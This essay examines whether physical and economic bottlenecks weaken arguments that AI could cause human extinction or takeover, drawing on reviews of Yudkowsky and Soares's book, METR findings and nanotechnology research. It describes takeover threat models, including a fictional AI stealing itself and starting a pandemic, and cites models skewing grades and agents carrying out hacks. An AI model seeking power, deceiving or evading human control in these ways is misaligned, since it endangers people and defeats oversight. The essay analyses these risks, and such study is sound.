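# Physical and economic bottleneck arguments against AI catastrophe, and the replies to them

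## The case for catastrophic risk and the premise that critics dispute

Some AI researchers, referred to here as proponents of catastrophic risk, believe that advanced AI could kill every human being or take permanent control of the world. Many of their critics point to physical and economic limits: experiments take time, factories need workers, businesses are slow to adopt new technology, and AI chips depend on a global supply chain. These limits are called bottlenecks, meaning inputs or steps that restrict the speed or size of a result however plentiful everything else becomes. Bottlenecks might make an AI catastrophe impossible, delay it, or rule out only one way for it to happen, depending on which part of the proponents' case they apply to.

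### The argument in four premises

The proponents' main argument runs as follows.

1. People will build AI systems far more capable than themselves. The usual word for such a system is superintelligence, meaning one that far exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive task.
2. These systems may pursue goals that their developers and users did not intend. Researchers call such a system misaligned.
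3. A misaligned system, or many of them together, could gain enough power to defeat human resistance.
4. People would not stop it in time, whether by declining to build it, by catching the danger early or by switching it off.

All four premises have to hold, so the probability of the conclusion is the product P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3), where each premise's probability assumes that the earlier ones are true. If every factor is 0.8 (an illustrative figure, not an estimate), the product is about 0.41. Lowering only the third factor to 0.1 reduces it to about 0.05. A critic who could bring that factor to zero would defeat the argument without disputing the other premises. Other routes to disaster would remain, however. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) lists a version of this argument, "competent non-aligned agents", as one of ten.

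The best-known strong version comes from *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. They mean the title literally, but conditionally. *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), from 80,000 Hours, restates their claim as being that the current trajectory towards superintelligence will kill everyone.

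Where the second premise says "may", Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain. The journalist Timothy B. Lee quotes their central passage in a critical review, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers failed to craft an intelligent mind and instead learned to grow one by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers little by little until its output improves. Engineers can do this without understanding the thinking that results, so, on this account, they can't dictate what it will aim at. The two compare the process to evolution, which gave the peacock a tail that makes it easier prey, and argue that rerunning evolution from much the same start would produce something wildly different.

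They are just as confident about the third premise, and think a superintelligence would beat humanity as easily as chess programs beat champions. They expect the machines' control of the physical world to grow over months rather than decades, with biology as one of the fastest routes. Humanity would get no second try after losing that badly and that fast, so the fourth premise needs little separate support.

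Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, reconstructs the argument more cautiously in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She divides it into three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, the outcomes they pursue will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and they will be able to take control of the future. In her account, they could take control rapidly, either through extraordinary inventions and scheming or through an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems improve themselves in a fast cycle. They could also do so gradually, by accumulating resources because they are cleverer than the people they compete with.

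She then identifies gaps in the argument, while allowing that each may have an answer she does not know of. A system can push towards an outcome without searching for every possible means to it, as a thermostat does, and much profitable AI might be closer to a thermostat than to a ruthless maximiser. Goals may also be too short-term to be dangerous. Someone who cares only about winning the current timed chess game has no reason to use that time amassing money for better chess later. A system's values could also differ a little from human ones without causing disaster, although nobody knows how close is close enough.

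Grace's doubts about power start from the observation that humans owe their position mostly to shared knowledge and cooperation, and only slightly to individual brilliance. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with a scientist as gifted as John von Neumann working on it. She therefore doubts that a machine somewhat smarter than one person would outdo a whole society. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she cannot see how anyone would come to find it overwhelmingly likely. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work already meets her objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. They do not discuss how hard it is to give AI the right goals, so their reply leaves a large part of the second premise unaddressed.

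### Where bottlenecks enter

The shortest statements of the case omit the step about power. In her slides *Will AI end everything?*, Grace gives a first pass that goes directly from very smart AI with bad goals to a bad future. In her second pass, she adds an intermediate step, asking how much cognitive labour will be working towards bad futures and how much towards good ones.

Critics who argue from bottlenecks point to different constraints, such as laboratory hours, electricity, robots and machine tools. They can grant that superintelligence is coming and that nobody knows how to give it the right goals, and still deny that an AI in a data centre could turn its plans into weapons or factories soon enough, or ever. Lee, for example, does not know when AI will surpass people but expects enough progress over the next decade to take the question seriously. He also agrees with the book that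 developers cannot reliably choose what an AI system will value. He writes in Understanding AI that the weakest link is the claim that such a system would become powerful enough to kill everyone.

Some bottleneck arguments also count against the fourth premise, because slow growth gives people time to notice what is happening and workers can shut down a machine that needs them. Lee also argues, on grounds unrelated to physical limits, that people threatened by one rogue system could ask rival systems for advice. The bottleneck arguments don't affect the second premise, since a copper shortage, for example, doesn't change the goals a system acquires in training. Someone fully persuaded by them should therefore think misaligned AI is as likely as before, and change their mind only about what it could do.

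### Extinction, takeover and catastrophe

Proponents and critics often argue about different outcomes because "catastrophe" can mean several things. Extinction is the death of every human. Takeover means AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse, whether or not anyone dies. Catastrophe, the broadest term, covers harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of major institutions, with or without a takeover.

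AI takeover, catastrophe and human extinction are different outcomes. If AI systems came to command the armies, banks and communications networks of every large state, while people kept running the power stations under their orders, that would be a takeover even though everyone was still alive. If a small group used an AI model to help design a virus, and the resulting pandemic killed twenty million people before a vaccine arrived, that would be a catastrophe, but governments would still govern and no AI system would control anything. If the virus killed everybody, it would cause extinction, also without a takeover.

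Yudkowsky and Soares argue for extinction. Grace's version is about AI systems taking control of the future from humans, which is closer to takeover and requires less of the machines. The pandemic falls outside the four-premise argument because it requires neither a superintelligence nor a machine with its own goals. Evidence against one of these outcomes may not make the others less likely.

### What a bottleneck argument can claim

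The conclusion also depends on what kind of limit the critic has in mind.

A delay claim is that AI gains power slowly. One reader of Lee's review asked whether a superintelligence could do its work on existing energy supplies, or would have to spend a decade fighting the planning and licensing system for another 100 gigawatts of power and transmission. A delay of a decade would postpone the catastrophe by ten years, but would avert it only if people used those years to prevent it. A delay claim therefore lowers the overall risk only through the fourth premise. On Grace's hopeful reading, a long period in which advanced AI is present but does only a small share of the world's thinking would probably rule out immediate death, and would improve humanity's chances of controlling a slow grab for power.

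A ceiling claim is that AI can never gain enough power. Only this kind of claim could refute the third premise outright. Lee makes one when he suggests that wars, elections and cultures are so complex that no intelligence, however great, could fully predict or control them. A ceiling refutes the premise only if it is below the level of power that would defeat human resistance, since a higher ceiling is compatible with everything proponents fear. A limit on power is also different from a limit on intelligence. Whether intelligence has a practical limit is a question about the first premise, and *Humanity's Special Power*, the online supplement to the first chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists it among the questions that the chapter answers.

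A dependence claim is that AI needs people to mine ore, repair the grid and make chips. If that is true, an AI system that needs to keep running has a strong reason not to kill everyone, at least until there is what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning systems and machinery that could maintain and copy themselves if every human died. Because this conclusion is only about what such a system would choose, it does not cover accidents or systems indifferent to their own survival. Takeover also remains possible, since rulers can depend completely on people, as they do in the power-station example.

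Critics seldom say which claim they are making, and may make several in one paragraph. Lee makes a ceiling claim when he says that no one will ever fully understand or control living organisms, then makes a delay claim a few sentences later when he says that real-world experiments are slow. If only the delay claim is right, he has shown much less than if both are.

### How capable AI systems are in November 2026

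Superintelligence does not exist, but the first premise is no longer remote. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent about eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main findings. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself, used chiefly as a research assistant by people who remain in charge. Faster growth in computing power did not cause it. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress in AI research, a finding that does not cover mining or manufacturing.

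Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complains that the redactions extend to the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers have still drawn large conclusions from the report. Cotra (2026), for example, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

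Evidence from ordinary work points to slower progress. At OpenAI, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. METR's newest tests of public models, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included a task in which models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research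 group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmark projections and real work is widening.

These findings can be reconciled, because progress is very fast on tasks where a computer can check the answer and much less consistent on tasks that call for judgement. Nobody yet knows how far progress on the first kind of task carries over to the second.

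The second and fourth premises have also become less remote. AI agents carried out several high-profile hacks earlier in 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, The Indian Express reports, while Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. None of this means today's systems could carry out a takeover. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, though METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

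There is much less evidence on the third premise. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays Anthropic's account that its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, directed more than a thousand subordinate agents for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system. The same model scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor.

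## Why critics so often argue from material limits

Arguments from material limits are well known but uncommon among reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). Of sixteen reviews that find some fault with the book, eleven question its second premise, that a superintelligence may have goals its makers did not intend. That count includes reviews that question whether strange goals would give it a motive to kill people. Six reviews question the first premise, that people will build a superintelligence, and six question the fourth, that people would fail to stop it. Only three question the third premise, that it could gain enough power to defeat human resistance, and all three appeal to material limits.

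A review counts as questioning a premise if the reviewer calls the premise false, doubtful or unsupported, and one review can count towards several premises. The sample is neither complete nor random, and sorting the reviews takes judgement, so the gap between eleven and three matters more than either figure.

### What the reviewers dispute

Lee's review in Understanding AI relies on material limits more than any other. He reduces the book's argument to three steps: people are on a path to superhuman AI, such systems will gain a lot of power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to ensure that they use it for good. He considers the second step the weakest, because experiments are slow and a rogue AI would start with far less than governments have.

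Lee knows that his focus is unusual. He writes that sceptics outside the AI industry mostly think superintelligence is too far off to worry about. Many people in the industry accept that it will arrive and be powerful, he says, but disagree about whether anyone can give it good goals. His own position is also rare in the reviews, although even reviewers outside the industry questioned the machine's goals more often than whether it would arrive.

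Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, relies less on material limits. His three questions are how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. On the second, he doubts that inventing microscopic self-replicating factories would be easy, especially for a system only moderately smarter than people. Most of his other doubts about a takeover concern security. AI companies could better protect their models from theft, biology laboratories could better secure their equipment, and cheap language models could check a suspect system's memory and emails for signs of malice.

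Reason's review *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* starts with goals, arguing that language models only predict and that predicting is different from acting. Google Maps, for example, can forecast a commute but cannot clear the traffic. This argument has become harder to defend since AI agents began hacking into other companies in July 2026, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in a post marking the first anniversary of the reviewed book. The review's material objection is that an AI that needs experiments must deal with markets, societies and ecosystems, which will react to what it does and constrain it. But they react to people too, and people have still emptied fisheries and caused financial crashes.

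*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, reaches the opposite verdict from Lee and calls the claim about power the book's strongest. The reviewer argues that a superintelligence would see through human plans as easily as a parent can tell from the glue on a five-year-old's hands who emptied the tube, and that even a perfect plan for confining it would probably fail because people would not follow it. The comparison with a parent shows how hard it would be to fool such a system, but Lee's question is how an AI would acquire the equivalents of the house, car and bank account that parents also control. The reviewer instead doubts whether anyone will build a general superintelligence, whether it would need long-term goals of its own, and whether a laboratory could stumble into one overnight.

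Critics raise several objections about goals. The reviewer in Changing Lanes' *Book Review* says the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. Transformer's *Book Review* mostly criticizes the prose, but the reviewer also asks why an AI with different goals would exterminate humans when humans keep monkeys around. Adam Becker, in The Atlantic, finds the idea of superintelligence vague. According to *触媒としての人工知能* ("AI as a catalyst") (yomoyomo, 2026), Becker also accuses the book's authors of projecting a billionaire's appetite for power and resources onto machines.

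Mowshowitz, who supports the book, collects more responses in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*. Jacob Aron of New Scientist disputes what it means for a machine to want something. The economist Robin Hanson thinks training probably reveals something about what an AI will want later, and suggests that people might have a long time to react to its behaviour and reward it. The columnist Matthew Yglesias agrees that a true superintelligence would be profoundly dangerous, but doubts that one is imminent.

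Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, says the authors don't explain how we would get to such an AI, why safeguards must fail, or why it would have to kill us. McLauchlan (2025), in *Book of the Day*, lists the objections that the technology might plateau, that the cost of models rises steeply, and that today's systems have no agency, but ends with some sympathy for the authors. Cost is an economic limit, but here it affects whether superintelligence arrives, not what it could do afterwards.

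In *More Was Possible*, Collier complains that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend the sudden leap from subhuman to superhuman AI. Without that leap, she argues, engineers would have more than one chance to get it right, because they could learn from weaker systems. She also doubts that AI values will be alien, since the models train on human writing.

Three reviewers do not dispute the book's premises. Grace Byron of The Washington Post, quoted in Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025), objects to vague instructions and too many fables. The New York Times reviewer complained that the book's terms are not defined, though a reader quoted by Mowshowitz says they are. yomoyomo accepts that the book's reasoning describes one possibility, then turns to present divisions in society, including the economist Maximilian Kasy's view that the serious conflict is between rulers and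 ruled, not between humanity and AI.

| Review | 1: people build it | 2: its goals threaten people | 3: it gains enough power | 4: nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Understanding AI | | | disputed | disputed |
| Kraus | | disputed | disputed | disputed |
| Reason | | disputed | disputed | |
| The Argument | disputed | disputed | | disputed |
| Collier | disputed | disputed | | disputed |
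| Ball | disputed | disputed | | disputed |
| McLauchlan | disputed | disputed | | |
| Becker, The Atlantic | disputed | disputed | | |
| Hanson | | disputed | | disputed |
| Transformer | | disputed | | |
| Changing Lanes | | disputed | | |
| Aron, New Scientist | | disputed | | |
| Yglesias | disputed | | | |
| Byron, The Washington Post | | | | |
| The New York Times | | | | |
| yomoyomo | | | | |

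The count leaves out favourable reviews such as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* and El Español's *Si alguien la crea, todos moriremos* (2026), whose reviewer takes the book as a warning more than a prediction. It also leaves out popular criticism that isn't a review, such as Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written after several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they build could kill billions of people. Newport's first point is also about the first premise. He says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create superintelligent AI.

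### The popular argument

The material argument is older than the book. In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, responded to predictions of a sudden technological singularity by criticising what he called "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued, for example, that nobody can work out how cells age just by reading the existing papers and thinking harder, because they would need to run experiments on living cells, which take time.

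Bryan Cantrill, a co-founder of the computer maker Oxide, gave an engineer's version of the argument in a 2023 talk called "Intelligence Is Not Enough". He described faults his company ran into while building a new server, and argued that solving them took persistence and teamwork as well as intelligence.

Stephen Pimentel, an engineer and essayist, makes a broader case in Blaze Media's *GOD-TIER AI?* that "the god-machine is not coming." He argues against a "fast takeoff", in which an AI starts improving itself and passes beyond human control, perhaps within hours. He points out that the printing press and the steam engine took decades or generations to change the world. AI needs a huge amount of energy, he says, and even if an AI designs a better chip, making it still depends on factories, rare minerals and global supply chains. The speed of light also limits computation, and some problems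 are provably too hard for any reasoner to solve exactly. He adds that civilisation already improves itself, and each advance is harder than the last.

That conclusion claims an upper limit on AI's effects, but most of the evidence for it concerns delay. The steam engine's deepest effects came decades after its invention, so if steam is the model for AI, we should expect enormous effects eventually. Manufacturing delays the use of a new chip but doesn't prevent it. Diminishing returns make progress harder, but Pimentel gives no point at which it would stop. These are good objections to a takeover that lasts an afternoon, but they are much weaker against one that lasts twenty years.

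Two of Pimentel's points, on the speed of light and intractable problems, describe real limits, so their force depends on how high those limits are. McLauchlan notes that transistors can already switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire a few hundred times at best. The speed of light therefore allows machines to be much faster than the human brain. Intractable problems are intractable for people too, and Pimentel accepts that machines can approximate the answers. In a conflict with humans, an AI would need only better approximations than theirs. Pimentel also doesn't estimate the energy, minerals or factory capacity at which growth must stop, so his argument doesn't show that these limits would do more than slow AI down.

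His other argument for this conclusion is that each new technology caused alarm and the world adapted each time. This argument is about how well people respond to danger, so it belongs to the fourth premise. It is also weaker when applied to a technology that might act against the people trying to adapt to it.

### What critics say in support of this approach

Several critics complain that they cannot test what proponents say about an AI's goals. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make that charge in their title, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, and the reviewer for Reason says the book rests on thought experiments and extrapolation. Claims about material limits are easier to check, since anyone can find out, for example, how long a chip factory takes to build.

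The difference is smaller than it sounds, because researchers can test what existing models seem to prefer. The reviewer for Changing Lanes describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts. About 74% of the grades were positive when the models learned that a negative grade would bring "punishment" on the transcript's author, but only 3% were when positive grades brought the punishment. The reviewer, who had faulted the book for never showing that capable AI must want things, concedes that AI might be starting to want things. Material claims also become harder to check when they concern superintelligence, because records of how long human engineers took to build a factory don't show how long far better engineers would take.

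Engineers can also draw on what they have seen go wrong. Cantrill's argument comes directly from his company's work, while Pimentel appeals to the "banal, time-consuming realities of engineering, manufacturing, and logistics" without describing a project of his own. Such experience is good evidence that new hardware fails in ways its designers did not foresee, but weaker evidence about how quickly a much larger and faster workforce would find the faults.

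Robots on public streets are a more familiar example. In 2016 Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years, but they didn't come close. Waymo's driverless taxis and Starship's small delivery robots do work, but both companies have expanded place by place over many years. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users less than three years after its launch, a figure Collier cites for another purpose. The comparison supports the critics' view that physical machines spread more slowly than software. But it is evidence only of delay, since the robots are spreading.

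Proponents have also made claims about the material world, which critics can answer in the same terms. Lee quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's "best wild guess" that a superintelligence would need less than a week to crack the secrets of DNA and design new forms of life. Collier makes fun of the tiny molecular machines, as strong as diamond, that appear in the book's fictional takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer that story as a forecast. Transformer quotes them saying that they expect a real superintelligence to use technology that people had not thought possible. Showing that one device is impractical therefore does not refute them, but they also give critics little that is definite enough to test.

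The order of events in the story also matters. In Kraus's summary, the fictional AI, called Sable, steals a copy of itself, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It becomes a true superintelligence only after that, and then invents self-replicating factories and covers the Earth with power plants. A critic who proved the factories impossible would still have to explain what would stop the pandemic.

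## Whether intelligence can replace experiments

Kelly's complaint about "thinkism" and Lee's remarks about slow experiments are versions of one argument, which has three premises.

1. An AI that set out to overpower humanity would need physical power that only new technology could give it.
2. Living things, societies and many materials are too complex for anyone to predict by thought alone, so developing that technology requires experiments.
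3. Experiments take time, and faster thinking does not shorten them.

If all three are true, the AI's power can grow no faster than its experiments allow. This is a delay claim. To make it a ceiling claim, a critic would have to add that no feasible number of experiments would be enough, which is much harder to defend.

### Biology in a week

Yudkowsky and Soares deny the second premise for biology. In passages that Lee quotes in Understanding AI, they argue that the hard part of making custom organisms is understanding the language of DNA and RNA, and that making the tools is comparatively easy. They say a tree is a factory that copies itself and turns air into wood, so a mind that understood biochemistry deeply enough could build such factories for its own purposes. They therefore guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to decipher DNA.

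Lee argues against this guess using the book's own opening chapters, which compare growing an AI with evolution, in which "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are." Organisms are grown systems too, so Lee asks why a superintelligence would be able to rearrange living things like Lego blocks if no amount of cleverness could predict what evolution would produce.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial answer to Lee's objection, because predicting the course of evolution is much harder than predicting what one protein will do. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded where decades of careful physical modelling had made slow progress. An AI could also grow organisms without understanding them, by making many variants and keeping those that worked. AI companies build their models in much the same way. But a computer can adjust a model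 and measure the result almost at once, whereas cells need time to divide. An AI that had to grow its organisms would again have to wait for experiments, so Lee's objection is strong against a one-week timescale.

This argument is weaker as a reason to feel safe. Lee may be right that nobody will ever fully understand or control a living organism, but people have changed organisms enormously without doing so. For example, farmers bred wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

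### A nanofactory on paper and in the laboratory

Yudkowsky's best-known example of what a superintelligence might build is molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble objects, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. He once called them "diamondoid bacteria". In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined how far real attempts to build them had got.

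titotal's first point is that nobody can simply calculate the design. The equations of quantum mechanics describe how atoms behave, but they are far too hard to solve exactly, so physicists use approximations, and these also become impractical as the number of atoms grows. One high-quality simulation can take days or weeks on a supercomputing cluster.

The Nanofactory Collaboration, which the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s, shows what the calculations can miss. Its members hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. They designed a tool tip to deposit a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In one set of simulations, a germanium version failed to deposit the atoms four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tip succeeded every time, a result that titotal finds hard to believe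 but admits to not knowing enough to judge.

Experiments never settled the question. Only one experimental team joined the project, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, and it gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group in the world had ever imaged the atoms on the diamond surface, so the team would have had no way to tell whether the carbon had stuck, and the work on the best tool tip was useless until somebody could. Moriarty's team moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch instead.

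titotal guesses that such nanotechnology is at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it is possible at all. AI would speed the work up, but people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment. Robots could take over those jobs, but building a fully automated laboratory would be a large project too. titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of noticing and stopping the attempt.

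This is good evidence that theory can miss a decisive practical problem. It is weaker evidence about how long a determined effort would take, because the project had less money than its leaders wanted and its one experimental team stopped within a year. titotal also considers only the next decade or so and assumes no intelligence explosion, which excludes the case that worries Yudkowsky most. Several readers objected to this. One pointed out that an AI could wait weeks or even months for a simulation if nobody noticed it. Another said that engineered bacteria could do the same harm without diamond, and titotal agrees that DNA-based machines are the most promising kind.

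A third reader replied that proponents who lose one mechanism and switch to another should become at least slightly less confident in their conclusion. That seems right, especially because Yudkowsky had offered nanotechnology as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. But their confidence should fall only a little if the new mechanism is more plausible than the old one, and the new one relies on bacteria, which already exist, rather than nanofactories, which do not.

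### How much time better thinking could save

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, accepts much of the critics' argument while expecting enormous progress. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate and works at ten to a hundred times human speed. He lists five things that would still limit it:

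- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and hardware set a minimum time for many experiments, and each experiment may depend on the last.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and being cleverer might not help much.
- **Complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can.
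- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments slow things down.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei's list covers the limits on what AI could do for people, and it changes for an AI that is trying to do harm. His human constraints include the rules for clinical trials, which an AI developing a weapon would ignore. Such an AI also wouldn't have to meet the requirement that a medicine be safe for nearly everyone who takes it. The other four limits apply whatever the AI's goals are.

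A simple example shows how the first limit works. Suppose a new technology requires 20 rounds of experiments, each lasting six weeks, and each round depends on the result of the one before. Human scientists also spend four weeks after each round deciding what to try next. Let *n* be the number of rounds, *e* the length of an experiment, *h* the time people spend thinking in each round, and *s* the factor by which AI speeds up that thinking. The total time is

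*T* = *n* × (*e* + *h*/*s*).

With human scientists, *s* is 1 and the project takes 20 × (6 + 4) = 200 weeks. As *s* grows, the total falls towards 120 weeks but never reaches it. If an AI already thinks a hundred times faster than people, making it even faster would save less than one more week. Any larger saving has to come from changing the experiments.

| How the work is done | Weeks |
|---|---|
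| Human scientists, 20 rounds in sequence | 200 |
| Instant thinking, same 20 rounds | 120 |
| Instant thinking, each round cut from six weeks to two | 40 |
| Instant thinking, experiments chosen well enough to halve the rounds | 60 |
| Instant thinking, five stages of four independent experiments | 30 |
| Instant thinking, all 20 experiments independent | 6 |

Extra laboratories help only in the last two rows, where some experiments do not depend on others. One way round this is to run the next experiment for every possible result of the current one. If each experiment has two possible results, three simultaneous experiments can do the work of two rounds in six weeks, and the project takes 60 weeks. But doing all 20 rounds at once would take more than a million experiments, most of them wasted. This method also fails if a result surprises the AI, or if one experiment produces the material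 that the next one needs.

Amodei's own forecast has the same structure. He guesses that powerful AI would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one. These views are consistent, even though the first implies a rate at least as fast as the second, because a hundred projects can run at the same time while each must still complete its own sequence of experiments. How soon a single dangerous technology could be developed therefore depends on how long the shortest sequence leading to it takes, which can't be inferred from a forecast for biology as a whole.

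### Where an AI might not have to wait

Proponents can reply that a cleverer scientist needs far fewer rounds of experiments. Amodei estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often. The same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck, and many could have been made years earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The point about repeated success is less convincing, because a scientist who makes one great discovery usually gets more money and better colleagues for the next.

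Simulation can also replace some experiments. It works best where experimenters have already collected a lot of data, as with the protein shapes AlphaFold learned from. It is less useful for a new kind of machine that nobody has measured, and titotal does not expect better theory to make experiments unnecessary there. But methods improve, and a commenter on LessWrong's *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of Amodei's bottlenecks. Critics cannot be confident of that, but their uncertainty does not show that a way exists for every step proponents need.

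Some answers are already in the literature. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that the expert who keeps a list of the problems didn't know about. The same ability could help someone find a forgotten result about a toxin.

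The strongest reply to the argument is that its first premise may be wrong, since an AI might not need any new technology. People already know how to make nerve agents and nuclear weapons, break into computers and bribe officials. Some of these require scarce materials or practical skill, and a laboratory trial with novices can test how much AI helps with the skill. But none requires a new scientific discovery, so the argument from experiments does not apply to them.

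### Mathematics and an enzyme

Two announcements in autumn 2026 allow a rough comparison between research that needs a laboratory and research that doesn't.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, grouped into 372 sets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question in theoretical computer science.

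Mathematicians have not confirmed most of this. About 42% of the main results have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Lean can show that an argument is valid, but not that the result is new or important. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Engadget says the independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted has confirmed the results, but International Business Times says the group has not endorsed them. OpenAI has not released the model or the prompts, so outsiders cannot repeat the work. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating the single-agent claims as unverified until outsiders can do so.

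Checking has therefore become the slow step. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. But an AI can use its proofs before mathematicians accept them, as long as they are known to be correct, and Lean can often verify that without a human referee. Biology has no equivalent of Lean, and biologists usually check ideas about cells by experiment.

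In the other announcement, on 23 September, Anthropic said that Claude had discovered a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* reports that they examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed 3,500 candidate systems to 20. One agent noticed a row of short, repeated pieces of DNA beside the gene for one of these enzymes, an arrangement resembling CRISPR. An expert would have needed weeks or months for the search, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

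Human scientists then made the system in Anthropic's laboratory and found that the repeated DNA produces distinct short RNAs. Nobody has shown that the system can edit genes, despite the headline in Financial Express. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes its function as unknown. Other scientists have not yet reviewed the preprint.

It is also unclear how much of the discovery was Claude's. Anthropic says its scientists gave only high-level direction. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme itself, so the company claims only the wider system as new. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a scientist at the University of Copenhagen says that his team had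 been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matches the team's work. To settle this, outsiders would need to know what Claude learned in training and what its agents looked up during the search.

If Claude found the system independently, the case supports the reply that someone clever enough could make important discoveries from existing data. But if it relied on the Copenhagen team's research, the 21 hours don't include the human work that came before. Even by Anthropic's account, AI shortened the search, and people still had to run experiments to find out what the system does.

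### Estimating how hard a technology is

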